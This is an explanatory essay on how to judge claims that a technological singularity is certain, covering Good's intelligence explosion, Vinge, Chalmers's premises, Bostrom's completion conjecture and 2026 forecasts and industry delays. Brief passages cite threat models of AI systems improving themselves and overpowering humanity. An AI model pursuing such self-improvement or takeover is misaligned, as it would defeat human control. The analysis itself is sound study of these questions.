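# How to judge a claim that a technological singularity is certain to occur

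## Singularity arguments and why they are hard to check

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it transforms human affairs. The usual argument for expecting one is that a machine good at designing machines could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, and before long people would share the world with machines far more intelligent than they are. Statisticians, computer scientists and science fiction writers have made versions of this argument since the middle of the twentieth century. Some think a singularity is likely and others call it inevitable, while some critics are just as sure that it will not happen.

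Claims that a singularity is certain, or certain not to happen, are hard to assess because the argument for a singularity is usually a paragraph or a few pages of ordinary prose, with its main terms undefined and several premises missing. Readers can accept the argument or dismiss it as nonsense without being able to say which step persuaded them.

### From Good to the speed explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a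 rapid rise that leaves human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The early steps of the argument are fairly safe. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later rewrote it as numbered premises, fills in a step that Good skipped. Chalmers (2010) reasons in *The Singularity* that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But an explosion also requires the gains to stay large and come quickly. Otherwise, each machine could beat the last while intelligence levelled off, going from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875 and never reaching 2. In the famous passage, Good gives no reason to expect either large or quick gains, only the word "unquestionably". Turing had been more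 guarded, writing in a 1951 text quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that "it seems probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, attached the word "singularity" to the idea. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this usage to his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as the first published statement that the singularity is bound to come. Vinge was less sure how it would happen, and held that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important".

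Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Most of these depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then speed up, he argued, because the new intelligences could create even greater ones in even less time. He also argued that bans would fail because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

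A separate line of argument concerns speed. Ray Solomonoff, a theorist of machine learning, took the cost of computing to halve every four years and asked what would happen once machines joined the people who bring that halving about. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start; let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start; and let *R* be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

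dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

where *A* is a constant that he chose so that a community of fixed size gives the old four-year halving. Money adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as researchers multiply. Each quantity drives the other, and the size of the community goes to infinity at a finite date. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community (*R* = 0.1), that date is about eleven years away. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations fail as one gets close, he wrote, and he located the weak point in the assumption that costs keep falling. Beyond the technologies then in sight, this rested on "a faith based on performance of the past".

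Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in 1996. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule out infinite speed, but thinks the reasoning still gives some grounds for expecting speeds far beyond the human. He also points out that this speed explosion is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or more intelligent without getting faster.

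### What the word covers

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people had mashed distinct theses into "Singularity paste". He separated three of them, each with a mild and a strong form.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technology speeds up its own development, so change today is faster than it was five hundred years ago. The strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when future inventions will arrive.

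The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that once minds smarter than ours drive events, people can no longer foresee them, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. The strong version is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence keeps rising until it reaches physical limits.

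The mild forms of the singularity arguments support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to forecast the world of 2099 contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts Good's explosion claim, under which the curve should bend sharply upward once machines do the research. If the chip trend continued undisturbed long after machines had passed human ability, that would therefore support accelerating change and count against Good's claim. A listener can't tell whether the trend supports "the singularity" until the person citing it says which version they mean.

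Anders Sandberg's longer list, in *Models of singularity* (2011), also has entries for self-improving technology in general and for simply the emergence of superintelligence, and Fisher and Severini count nine overlapping conceptions in a later version. Chalmers uses "singularity" only for the explosion that Good described. Even "intelligence explosion" is now being divided into types. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs more chip factories as well.

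### Trend, mechanism and certainty

A trend is a regularity in past data, such as Solomonoff's halving of computing costs every four years. The data alone do not show why the trend held or whether it will continue. A mechanism is a causal account of why something would happen and under which conditions, such as Good's loop, in which better designers build better designers. Certainty, expressed by words like "unquestionably", is a probability so close to 1 that the person who holds it ignores the alternatives.

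In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts an episode from nuclear physics in which a trend and a mechanism supported opposite predictions. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again. Fermi understood the fission process and had calculated the point at which each neutron would lead, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron. He ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Fermi was confident because he understood the mechanism and could calculate its key quantity. Yudkowsky, who believes in the intelligence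 explosion, concedes that nobody understood as well how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

Vinge's 1993 paper shows how a writer can slide from trend to certainty in steps that each look small. He starts with the steady improvement in computer hardware and, "based largely on this trend", states a belief about the next thirty years. He then describes the mechanism, greater intelligence creating still greater intelligence, and writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." At this stage he still treats the "if" as an open question. He has just discussed the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, which would leave the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and has said that in this case "we might never see a Singularity". But when he sums up his argument a little later, he drops the "if" and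 calls the singularity's coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. His point about competition bears only on whether people would refrain from building something they were able to build, not on whether they will be able to build it.

### Credence and conditional probability

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Chalmers wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was over one-half, and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Even readers who disagree with these estimates can see from them how far from certain he was, which they could not see if he had only used a word like "inevitable" or "absurd".

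Good was a Bayesian statistician. Bayesians start with a probability for a claim and revise it as evidence comes in, but no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new evidence could still change his mind. By that standard, he either used the word "unquestionably" loosely or made a rare mistake.

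A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. The chance that a given street is wet may be 0.1, but it is close to 1 supposing that it is raining. Good's word "unquestionably" applies to what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He was much more cautious about whether anyone would build one. In a later sentence, which Vinge quotes, he called it "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second. If Good gave the machine a probability of 0.6 (an illustrative figure), and the intelligence explosion a probability of 1 if the machine was built, he gave an explosion by 2000 a probability of 0.6. So he was far from certain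 that the explosion would come by then, and people who quote the "unquestionably" passage without the later sentence make him sound surer than he was.

Vinge was sometimes careful in this way too. In an interview on Elon University's pages about him, he describes his vision as "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human would follow soon after. Someone could give that conditional claim a credence of 0.95 and still think a singularity improbable because they doubt that people will ever make machines as smart as humans.

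### Why the prose versions resist checking

Some singularity arguments are hard to check because key words change meaning between steps. Yudkowsky introduced his 1996 calculation as being about smarter beings inventing still smarter beings, but the quantity that doubles in it is computer power. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in a two-sentence mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest*, that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two *subjective* years. Good's argument also changes the meaning of "intelligence". In his definition it means superiority at everything, but in his inference it means skill at designing machines, which a system might have without the rest.

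The obvious remedy is to define the terms, but a definition can stray from the original question. Yudkowsky gives the example of a critic who defines self-improvement as an increase in the algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest complete description) of an isolated program. Under that definition, one can prove that self-improvement goes no faster than the logarithm of time. The proof is sound but has almost nothing to do with whether a machine could redesign its own chips. A reader needs a definition precise enough that the term keeps the same meaning from premise to conclusion, and close enough to the original question that the answer still matters.

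Other premises are unstated. Good's paragraph assumes that getting smarter does not become harder so fast that smarter beings take longer over each step. Hanson raised this possibility and wrote, "We know far too little to say that this isn't the case," as quoted in Yudkowsky's post in the same exchange. Good also moves from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen, which assumes that somebody sets it to the task and that neither war nor policy gets in the way. Readers fill such gaps mostly without noticing, and two people who disagree about the paragraph may simply have filled them differently. Yudkowsky thinks a formal treatment is most useful here because it forces people to write down the parts of a theory they had left in the back of their minds.

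The claim also cannot be fully tested before the event. Fermi could check his understanding at every pull of the rod, well short of the dangerous point. Vinge thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, and if the singularity is an event horizon, nothing useful can be said in advance about what follows. Vinge did propose some partial tests. In 1993 he wrote that if no singularity was on the way, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) added other signs that none was coming, including the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware that lagged behind Moore's law. Such signs should raise or lower a person's confidence in the claim, but they can do so only if that person said beforehand what would count against it.

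The evidence is also scattered across fields that have little contact with each other. In 2013 Yudkowsky compiled a list of facts that people had cited on the question. Exponential increases in computing power produce only linear gains in a chess program's playing strength. Humans have roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and seem to get much more than four times the real-world return. The world's output of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years, yet he doubted that 1970 to 2010 brought more global change than 1930 to 1970. He admitted that such a list seems able to support either side, and that it tempts people to pick the example that suits them. He answered that all the facts are true at once, because they describe returns on different kinds of investment, and that a good causal model should fit all of them. This is sensible advice, but following it requires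 a person or group that knows computer science, human evolution and the economics of research, so most readers can check only part of the case and must take the rest on trust.

Few institutions were checking singularity arguments. Good's article received little appreciation when it appeared, and Chalmers notes that the later discussion took place largely on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at workshops run by an independent institute. Much of that discussion was sharp, and Vinge took part when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his singularity for two weeks on the Extropians email list. But a mailing list has no editor to make people answer an objection before repeating a claim. Fisher and Severini suspect that this lack of checking affected the survey evidence too. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge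 and Kurzweil and relied on polls of experts for his dates. About 68 per cent of the respondents in one such survey came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, so he may have relied in part on the same opinions he had rejected.

### A quarrel about history

Fisher and Severini, who work in political science at Georgetown University, sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They find that much of the disagreement between the two camps concerns history and how technology changes, and comparatively little concerns technical facts about AI. Everyone in the debate has to take a view on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep pace with them or fall behind.

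Their best example is a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose own research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in human progress, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. The two curves look alike until the flattening starts, and no one can tell which of them history as a whole resembles from knowledge of present-day chips, however detailed.

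This is a persuasive reading of prominent authors, but Fisher and Severini did not count disagreements or question the participants. They also overstate the case when they write that none of the three questions admits of scientific proof, because proof is too high a standard. Economists measure whether new ideas are getting harder to find, and Fisher and Severini themselves cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. That estimate cannot settle what happens once machines do the research, but it should affect how confident a person is.

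Their distinction between strong and weak versions of each camp is useful here. A weak transformationalist calls the change likely. A strong one has to be sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that past patterns will persist and that growth will stay exponential, and it is hard to be sure of all three. By contrast, several of the strong skeptics in their account, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, mainly decline to make long-range predictions. That is different from predicting that nothing will happen, and a person who goes from "nobody can know" to "it will never come" makes as big a leap as Vinge did.

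Fisher and Severini hold the universities partly responsible for the state of the argument. Historians, philosophers of science and political theorists study these questions, but many have dismissed the long-run versions, especially when they came from the technology industry. The debate therefore went on without the discipline of academic criticism and publication. Chalmers, a philosopher, had made a similar complaint fifteen years earlier, when he called his colleagues' resistance a shame. The neglect has practical consequences, because companies and governments that believe machines of general human ability will arrive whatever they themselves do have a strong reason to race to build them. Fisher and Severini argue that if such machines do become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed they were.

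## Stating exactly what is said to be certain

Someone who says "the singularity is coming" may mean that it could happen, that it probably will, or that nothing can prevent it. To judge the claim, a reader has to establish what event is predicted, what observable sign would show that it has happened, by when, under what conditions and with what probability. Even well-informed people often leave some of these out.

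Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) collected several predictions after METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that development at the AI company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He names an event and a year but no conditions, and a reader has to guess how much doubt "it seems" conveys. Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. That sounds more alarming than Kokotajlo's sentence but commits him to less, since a reasonable chance could be one in ten. Ajeya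 Cotra of METR expected AI systems to overpower humanity easily if a feedback loop of AI improving AI runs its course, but she doesn't say in that sentence how likely the loop is.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people discussing AI timelines were talking about different events, and he gave a better-formed forecast. He put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though not far under. If people did nothing to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, defines the term as a system that matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates the work. Mowshowitz's forecast therefore has an event, dates, a condition and a rough probability, but it doesn't include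 a sign that outsiders could see. Such a system would first be used inside a company, which might not publish the evidence. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary. People could therefore argue for a year after the event about whether it had happened.

### One claim in five strengths

A testable version of the claim has to cover both the growth in machine intelligence and the change in human affairs. One such version, *E*, is that AI systems do all the research that produces their successors, and within five years of that point the world's economic output doubles in four years or less. These figures are only illustrative. Output now grows about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so ordinary growth would not satisfy *E*. *E* might miss a singularity that killed most people, because the economy could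 shrink, so a reader worried about that case would need to add a clause for it.

The deadline will be the end of 2040. The condition, "development continues", will mean that world spending on AI research stays at or above its 2026 level after inflation. The vague sentence can then become any of these:

1. **Possible:** *E* could happen.
2. **Likely some day:** *E* will probably happen, with no date given.
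3. **Certain some day if development continues:** *E* is bound to happen eventually, provided the spending lasts.
4. **Likely by a date:** *E* will probably happen by the end of 2040.
5. **Certain by a date:** *E* is bound to happen by the end of 2040.

The order is only roughly one of strength, because the conditional claim stands somewhat apart from the others. Let *C* be "development continues". Then

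P(E) = P(E | C) · P(C) + P(E | not C) · P(not C)

A person who is certain of *E* given *C* sets P(E | C) at 1, which guarantees only that P(E) is at least P(C). If she expects a war or a lasting ban to prevent *C*, P(C) may be as low as 0.3. The strength of the word "inevitable" then depends mostly on P(C), a judgement about politics and economics.

Showing that *E* is possible takes an argument from physics and engineering. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recommends a method the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physical laws to work out what systems nobody can yet build could do. Human brains already show that matter can do research. Whether machines could do it fast enough to double the economy in four years is a harder question, and answering it would not establish whether anyone will build them.

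A person can show that *E* is likely some day without giving a timetable, but needs reasons to think that people will succeed and that nothing will stop them first. Distant outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will predictably be at her destination after five. The example works because travellers usually know that the destination exists and that a road leads there, whereas a forecaster of *E* has to argue for both.

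A claim that a singularity will occur by a given date, such as 2040, depends on how fast AI systems improve, how much work remains, and how quickly an economy can absorb what they produce. The forecaster has to estimate each of these and say how wrong the estimates could be. The date also makes the claim testable. If 2040 passes without a singularity, that is evidence against the claim, though a single miss does not refute a forecast that said only "likely".

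Astronomers can justifiably be certain of an eclipse's date decades ahead because they know the equations, have measured the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and don't have to predict human decisions. Anyone certain that *E* will happen by 2040 needs comparable knowledge of how research by machines would go, and also of what companies, voters and armies will do before then.

### Strong and weak believers

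Fisher and Severini distinguish weak transformationalists, who attach conditions to their belief, from strong ones, who drop them. Bostrom, whom they place in the weak group, names two conditions, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible. He thinks both probably hold but that nobody can guarantee either in advance.

The strong position needs something to replace those conditions. Kurzweil supplies a law that covers the whole history of the universe, from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to human technology, and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the language of social science in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, citing demand, costs and the incentives of chief executives. But Fisher and Severini find that he also writes about technology as if it had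 its own logic that will play out regardless. If they are right, he has assumed the inevitability that the incentives were supposed to establish.

Scholars call this assumption technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change, and objects that this view understates how much institutions and interests steer what people build. The paper grants that determinists are right to stress hard limits such as energy supply. But such limits can only rule out futures, so they don't establish that *E* will happen unless *E* is shown to be the only possibility left.

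### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most careful version of "certain some day if development continues" is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. His reason is that there are usually several routes to a capability. If nobody funds the direct route, someone may find an indirect one, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not, in the long run, whether it does.

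Bostrom explains that the conjecture would be wrong if some capability were consistent with the laws of physics but so hard to develop that even endless effort would never reach it. It would also be wrong if people were able to develop a technology but never did, even though science continued. He also allows that someone could accept the conjecture and expect scientific effort to end before it is complete.

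Even if the conjecture is true, it supports belief in a singularity less than it first appears to. It concerns capabilities, while *E* is an event, and Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. If people learned to automate AI research but allowed it only under strict limits, the conjecture would be satisfied without *E* ever occurring. The conjecture also assumes that the technology is possible, which is disputed, and it gives no dates. Bostrom thinks one could hold that a re-run of history might have had no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of invention.

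The condition is about science as a whole. A law against AI research would leave biology, physics and computing in place, so development efforts would not "effectively cease", and the conjecture implies that the capability would still arrive by another route. Anyone who thinks a ban could prevent it permanently therefore disagrees with the conjecture.

### Whether competition rules out restraint

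Vinge thought bans would fail because of competition. The historical record is mixed. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning since scientists in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and nobody has produced a verified human clone. Most states have joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily halted certain gene-splicing experiments, and within about a year they had agreed on safety rules and were preparing to resume. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became children, which was taboo among scientists almost everywhere. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

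Because people do not invent everything they could, or deploy everything they invent, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes a separate requirement that nobody deliberately slows AI after seeing where it is heading. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with human ability across most tasks.) The paper cites existing bans on some uses of facial recognition and armed robots.

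The usual reply is that AI is a different kind of prize. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor, or even from the control of fire. He argues that the recipe is simple and that if one company declined to follow it, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. He also argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, because the economic and military value is vast and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

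This reply works fairly well for cloning, since a cloned child gives a state no power over its rivals. It works less well for biological weapons, which had military value but which many states gave up anyway. Amodei also weakens the reply in the same essay, where he proposes to slow authoritarian countries for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them. He remarks in a note that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If so, one important means of enforcement exists, although using it on rivals is much easier than getting every country to accept it at home. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds precedents for effort on the scale required when political will is strong. It presents domestic rules as more promising than international ones, but neither as very promising.

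Rivals would not necessarily keep up their pace either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and published ideas. When the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. These are one analyst's estimates, but they bear directly on the step in Amodei's argument where everyone else keeps going.

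Competition makes it likely that AI development will continue for years, but not necessarily for as long as *E* might take. Past bans don't show that restraint will last either, because a ban that has held for thirty years may still break, and a single defector needs to succeed only once to obtain a capability. The possibility of restraint therefore weakens a claim that *E* will happen by a given date much more than a claim that it will happen some day.

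### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its latest model. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, the company had moved it from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. In January 2026 Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight moderation. By the time of the announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thought that stopping was "infeasible and undesirable" but was convinced that the industry had to slow down. Nothing in the technology forced the delay, and he said that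 no incident had prompted it.

The effect on what AI can do, and when, may be tiny. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research, so most of the work that leads to better models went on. Other measures cause longer delays in the same model. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If that rule stayed in force throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

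Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. He and his colleagues also want AI research paused as soon as possible, which gives them some reason to regard modest measures as inadequate. Still, the direction of the estimates is believable. Companies can choose to go slower, but one company acting alone barely delays the date, and a rule that covers the research process delays it more. A five-month delay could make false a claim that something was certain to happen by the end of 2027, but it would hardly affect a claim that it was likely by the end of 2040.

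### When believing it helps to make it true

Believing that the singularity is inevitable can make it more likely. Suppose a company would prefer that nobody built superintelligent machines, but is sure its rivals will build them whatever it does. If it held back, it would lose its lead without stopping them, so it builds the machines too. Its rivals see this and become more certain that holding back is pointless. Every company in the race can act this way even if they all want the race to end.

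The AI industry shows signs of this state of mind. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo on a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. This is only one observer's impression. Early in his January essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But he doesn't apply the same warning when he describes the building of powerful AI as probably inevitable, and his argument that others will build it anyway is the same argument that leads each developer to continue.

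Belief that a technology is inevitable can also influence legislation. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. She found that participants used stories about AI's past and future to argue for some kinds of regulation and to cast others as infeasible. A legislator who accepts that nothing can stop a technology has no reason to try to slow it, and the failure to try then looks like proof that it was unstoppable. Leach herself attributes the pursuit of general AI to choices by powerful people at a small number of companies.

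Belief in a prediction can also help prevent it from coming true. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* observes that a society that came to believe AI was seriously dangerous might act to slow it. Something like this happened in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the sudden speed of AI progress since the summer as a reason for slowing down. A forecaster should count the effects of belief in both directions when setting a probability, but neither effect supports certainty, because people can change their minds.

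### Definitions loosened after the fact

A forecast can also appear to come true because the forecaster has changed what it means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He then predicted what AI would probably do in 2026 and 2027, which nobody could do from beyond Vinge's event horizon, and remarked that the world was so far much less weird than one might expect. He kept Vinge's vocabulary but dropped the features by which Vinge's readers would have recognised the event. A charitable reading is that Altman meant a process had begun that will end in a singularity, but that is still a prediction and needs a date and a probability.

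Disputes over whether general AI has arrived have the same source. Leach compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's, from 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's is a type of AI that *aims* to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Because this states an aim rather than a level of ability, no test could show that anyone had reached it. OpenAI's is closer to testable, but it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to wages, hours or kinds of task, or whether physical work counts. If a system outperformed everyone at desk work but could not mend a pipe, two people could agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether it is general AI.

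"Recursive self-improvement" can be treated the same way. In a passage of his November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes it as a broad spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters data, for which Anthropic has used AI models for years. At the other end, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he says they cannot yet do. Someone who predicted "recursive self-improvement by 2026" could point to the mundane end and claim to have been right.

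A reader can detect a changed forecast by finding its earliest written version and asking whether its first readers would have accepted today's events as the thing predicted. If not, the speaker has made a new claim, which deserves no credit for the old one's success. Critics can cheat in the same way, by naming a task that would prove real intelligence and then naming a harder one once a machine has done it.

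### Conditions that cannot fail

"The singularity will come unless something prevents it" is true whatever happens, because if the singularity never comes, something prevented it. Few people state the claim this way, but a proviso such as "if progress continues" has the same effect when the only evidence that progress stopped is that the singularity did not arrive. Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" carries the same risk. A forecast with no conditions at all, which the philosopher Karl Popper called prophecy, is at the other extreme.

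Bostrom's conjecture is not empty in this way, because it would be false if a capability stayed out of reach forever. But no amount of waiting could show that it was false. After five hundred years without success, a defender could still say that the effort had not gone on long enough, or that it had effectively ceased at some point. Bostrom does not say how far research must decline before it has effectively ceased.

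A reader can test a condition by asking whether someone who knew nothing about the outcome could tell that it had been met. Spending on AI research passes this test, since an accountant could check it in any year without knowing whether there had been a singularity. Suppose someone says that *E* is certain by 2040 if development continues, meaning that spending on AI research stays above its 2026 level. If spending stays above that level and *E* has not happened when 2041 begins, the claim has failed. The person who made it may well be right that the money went into the wrong kind of research, but the condition covered only the amount spent.

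## Rewriting the argument as premises and a conclusion

A claim may name an event, a date and a condition even though nobody has written out the reasoning behind it. Chalmers wrote out the reasoning in Good's paragraph as premises and a conclusion. He wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which premise they reject and what they would have to accept as a result.

### Three levels and three premises

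Chalmers first defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", in his special sense, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has an equivalence premise, an extension premise and an amplification premise:

1. Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, people will create AI.
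2. Extension: if they do, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept all three premises and reject the conclusion.

The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the total of these periods. Chalmers chose them to make his prediction "conservative rather than radical", so his argument does not support certainty about a date such as 2045. The conclusion also covers only the existence of AI++. Chalmers expects such machines to have an enormous effect on the world, but anyone who uses "singularity" to mean a transformation of human affairs needs a fourth premise stating that effect.

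A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He did not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that could make the argument empty. If researchers had peace, money and the desire to succeed, but each machine was only slightly better than the last until progress stopped, the amplification premise would be false even though there was no defeater.

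Shortages are harder to classify. If progress stopped because the next machine needed more electricity than the world could generate, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, which would leave the argument intact. A critic could answer that the machines never had the capacity to build a successor, which would refute the argument. Chalmers admits in a footnote that resource limits could be classified either way, and thinks this matters little for his purposes. It matters more for a claim that the conclusion is certain, and anyone making that claim should decide in advance which shortages count as defeaters.

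### Support for the first two premises

One argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, and that people will before long be able to emulate it. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves like a human brain counts as AI. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so philosophers who think an emulation would lack consciousness can still accept the premise. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but he can accept the premise too, because engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Someone who thinks that something non-physical steers human behaviour will find the premise much harder to accept. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but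 does not regard the matter as settled.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they have shown it to be impossible only in practice and with current mathematics. Even on his reading, their argument could cast doubt on a timetable. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers gave "seat-of-the-pants" estimates of about a century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

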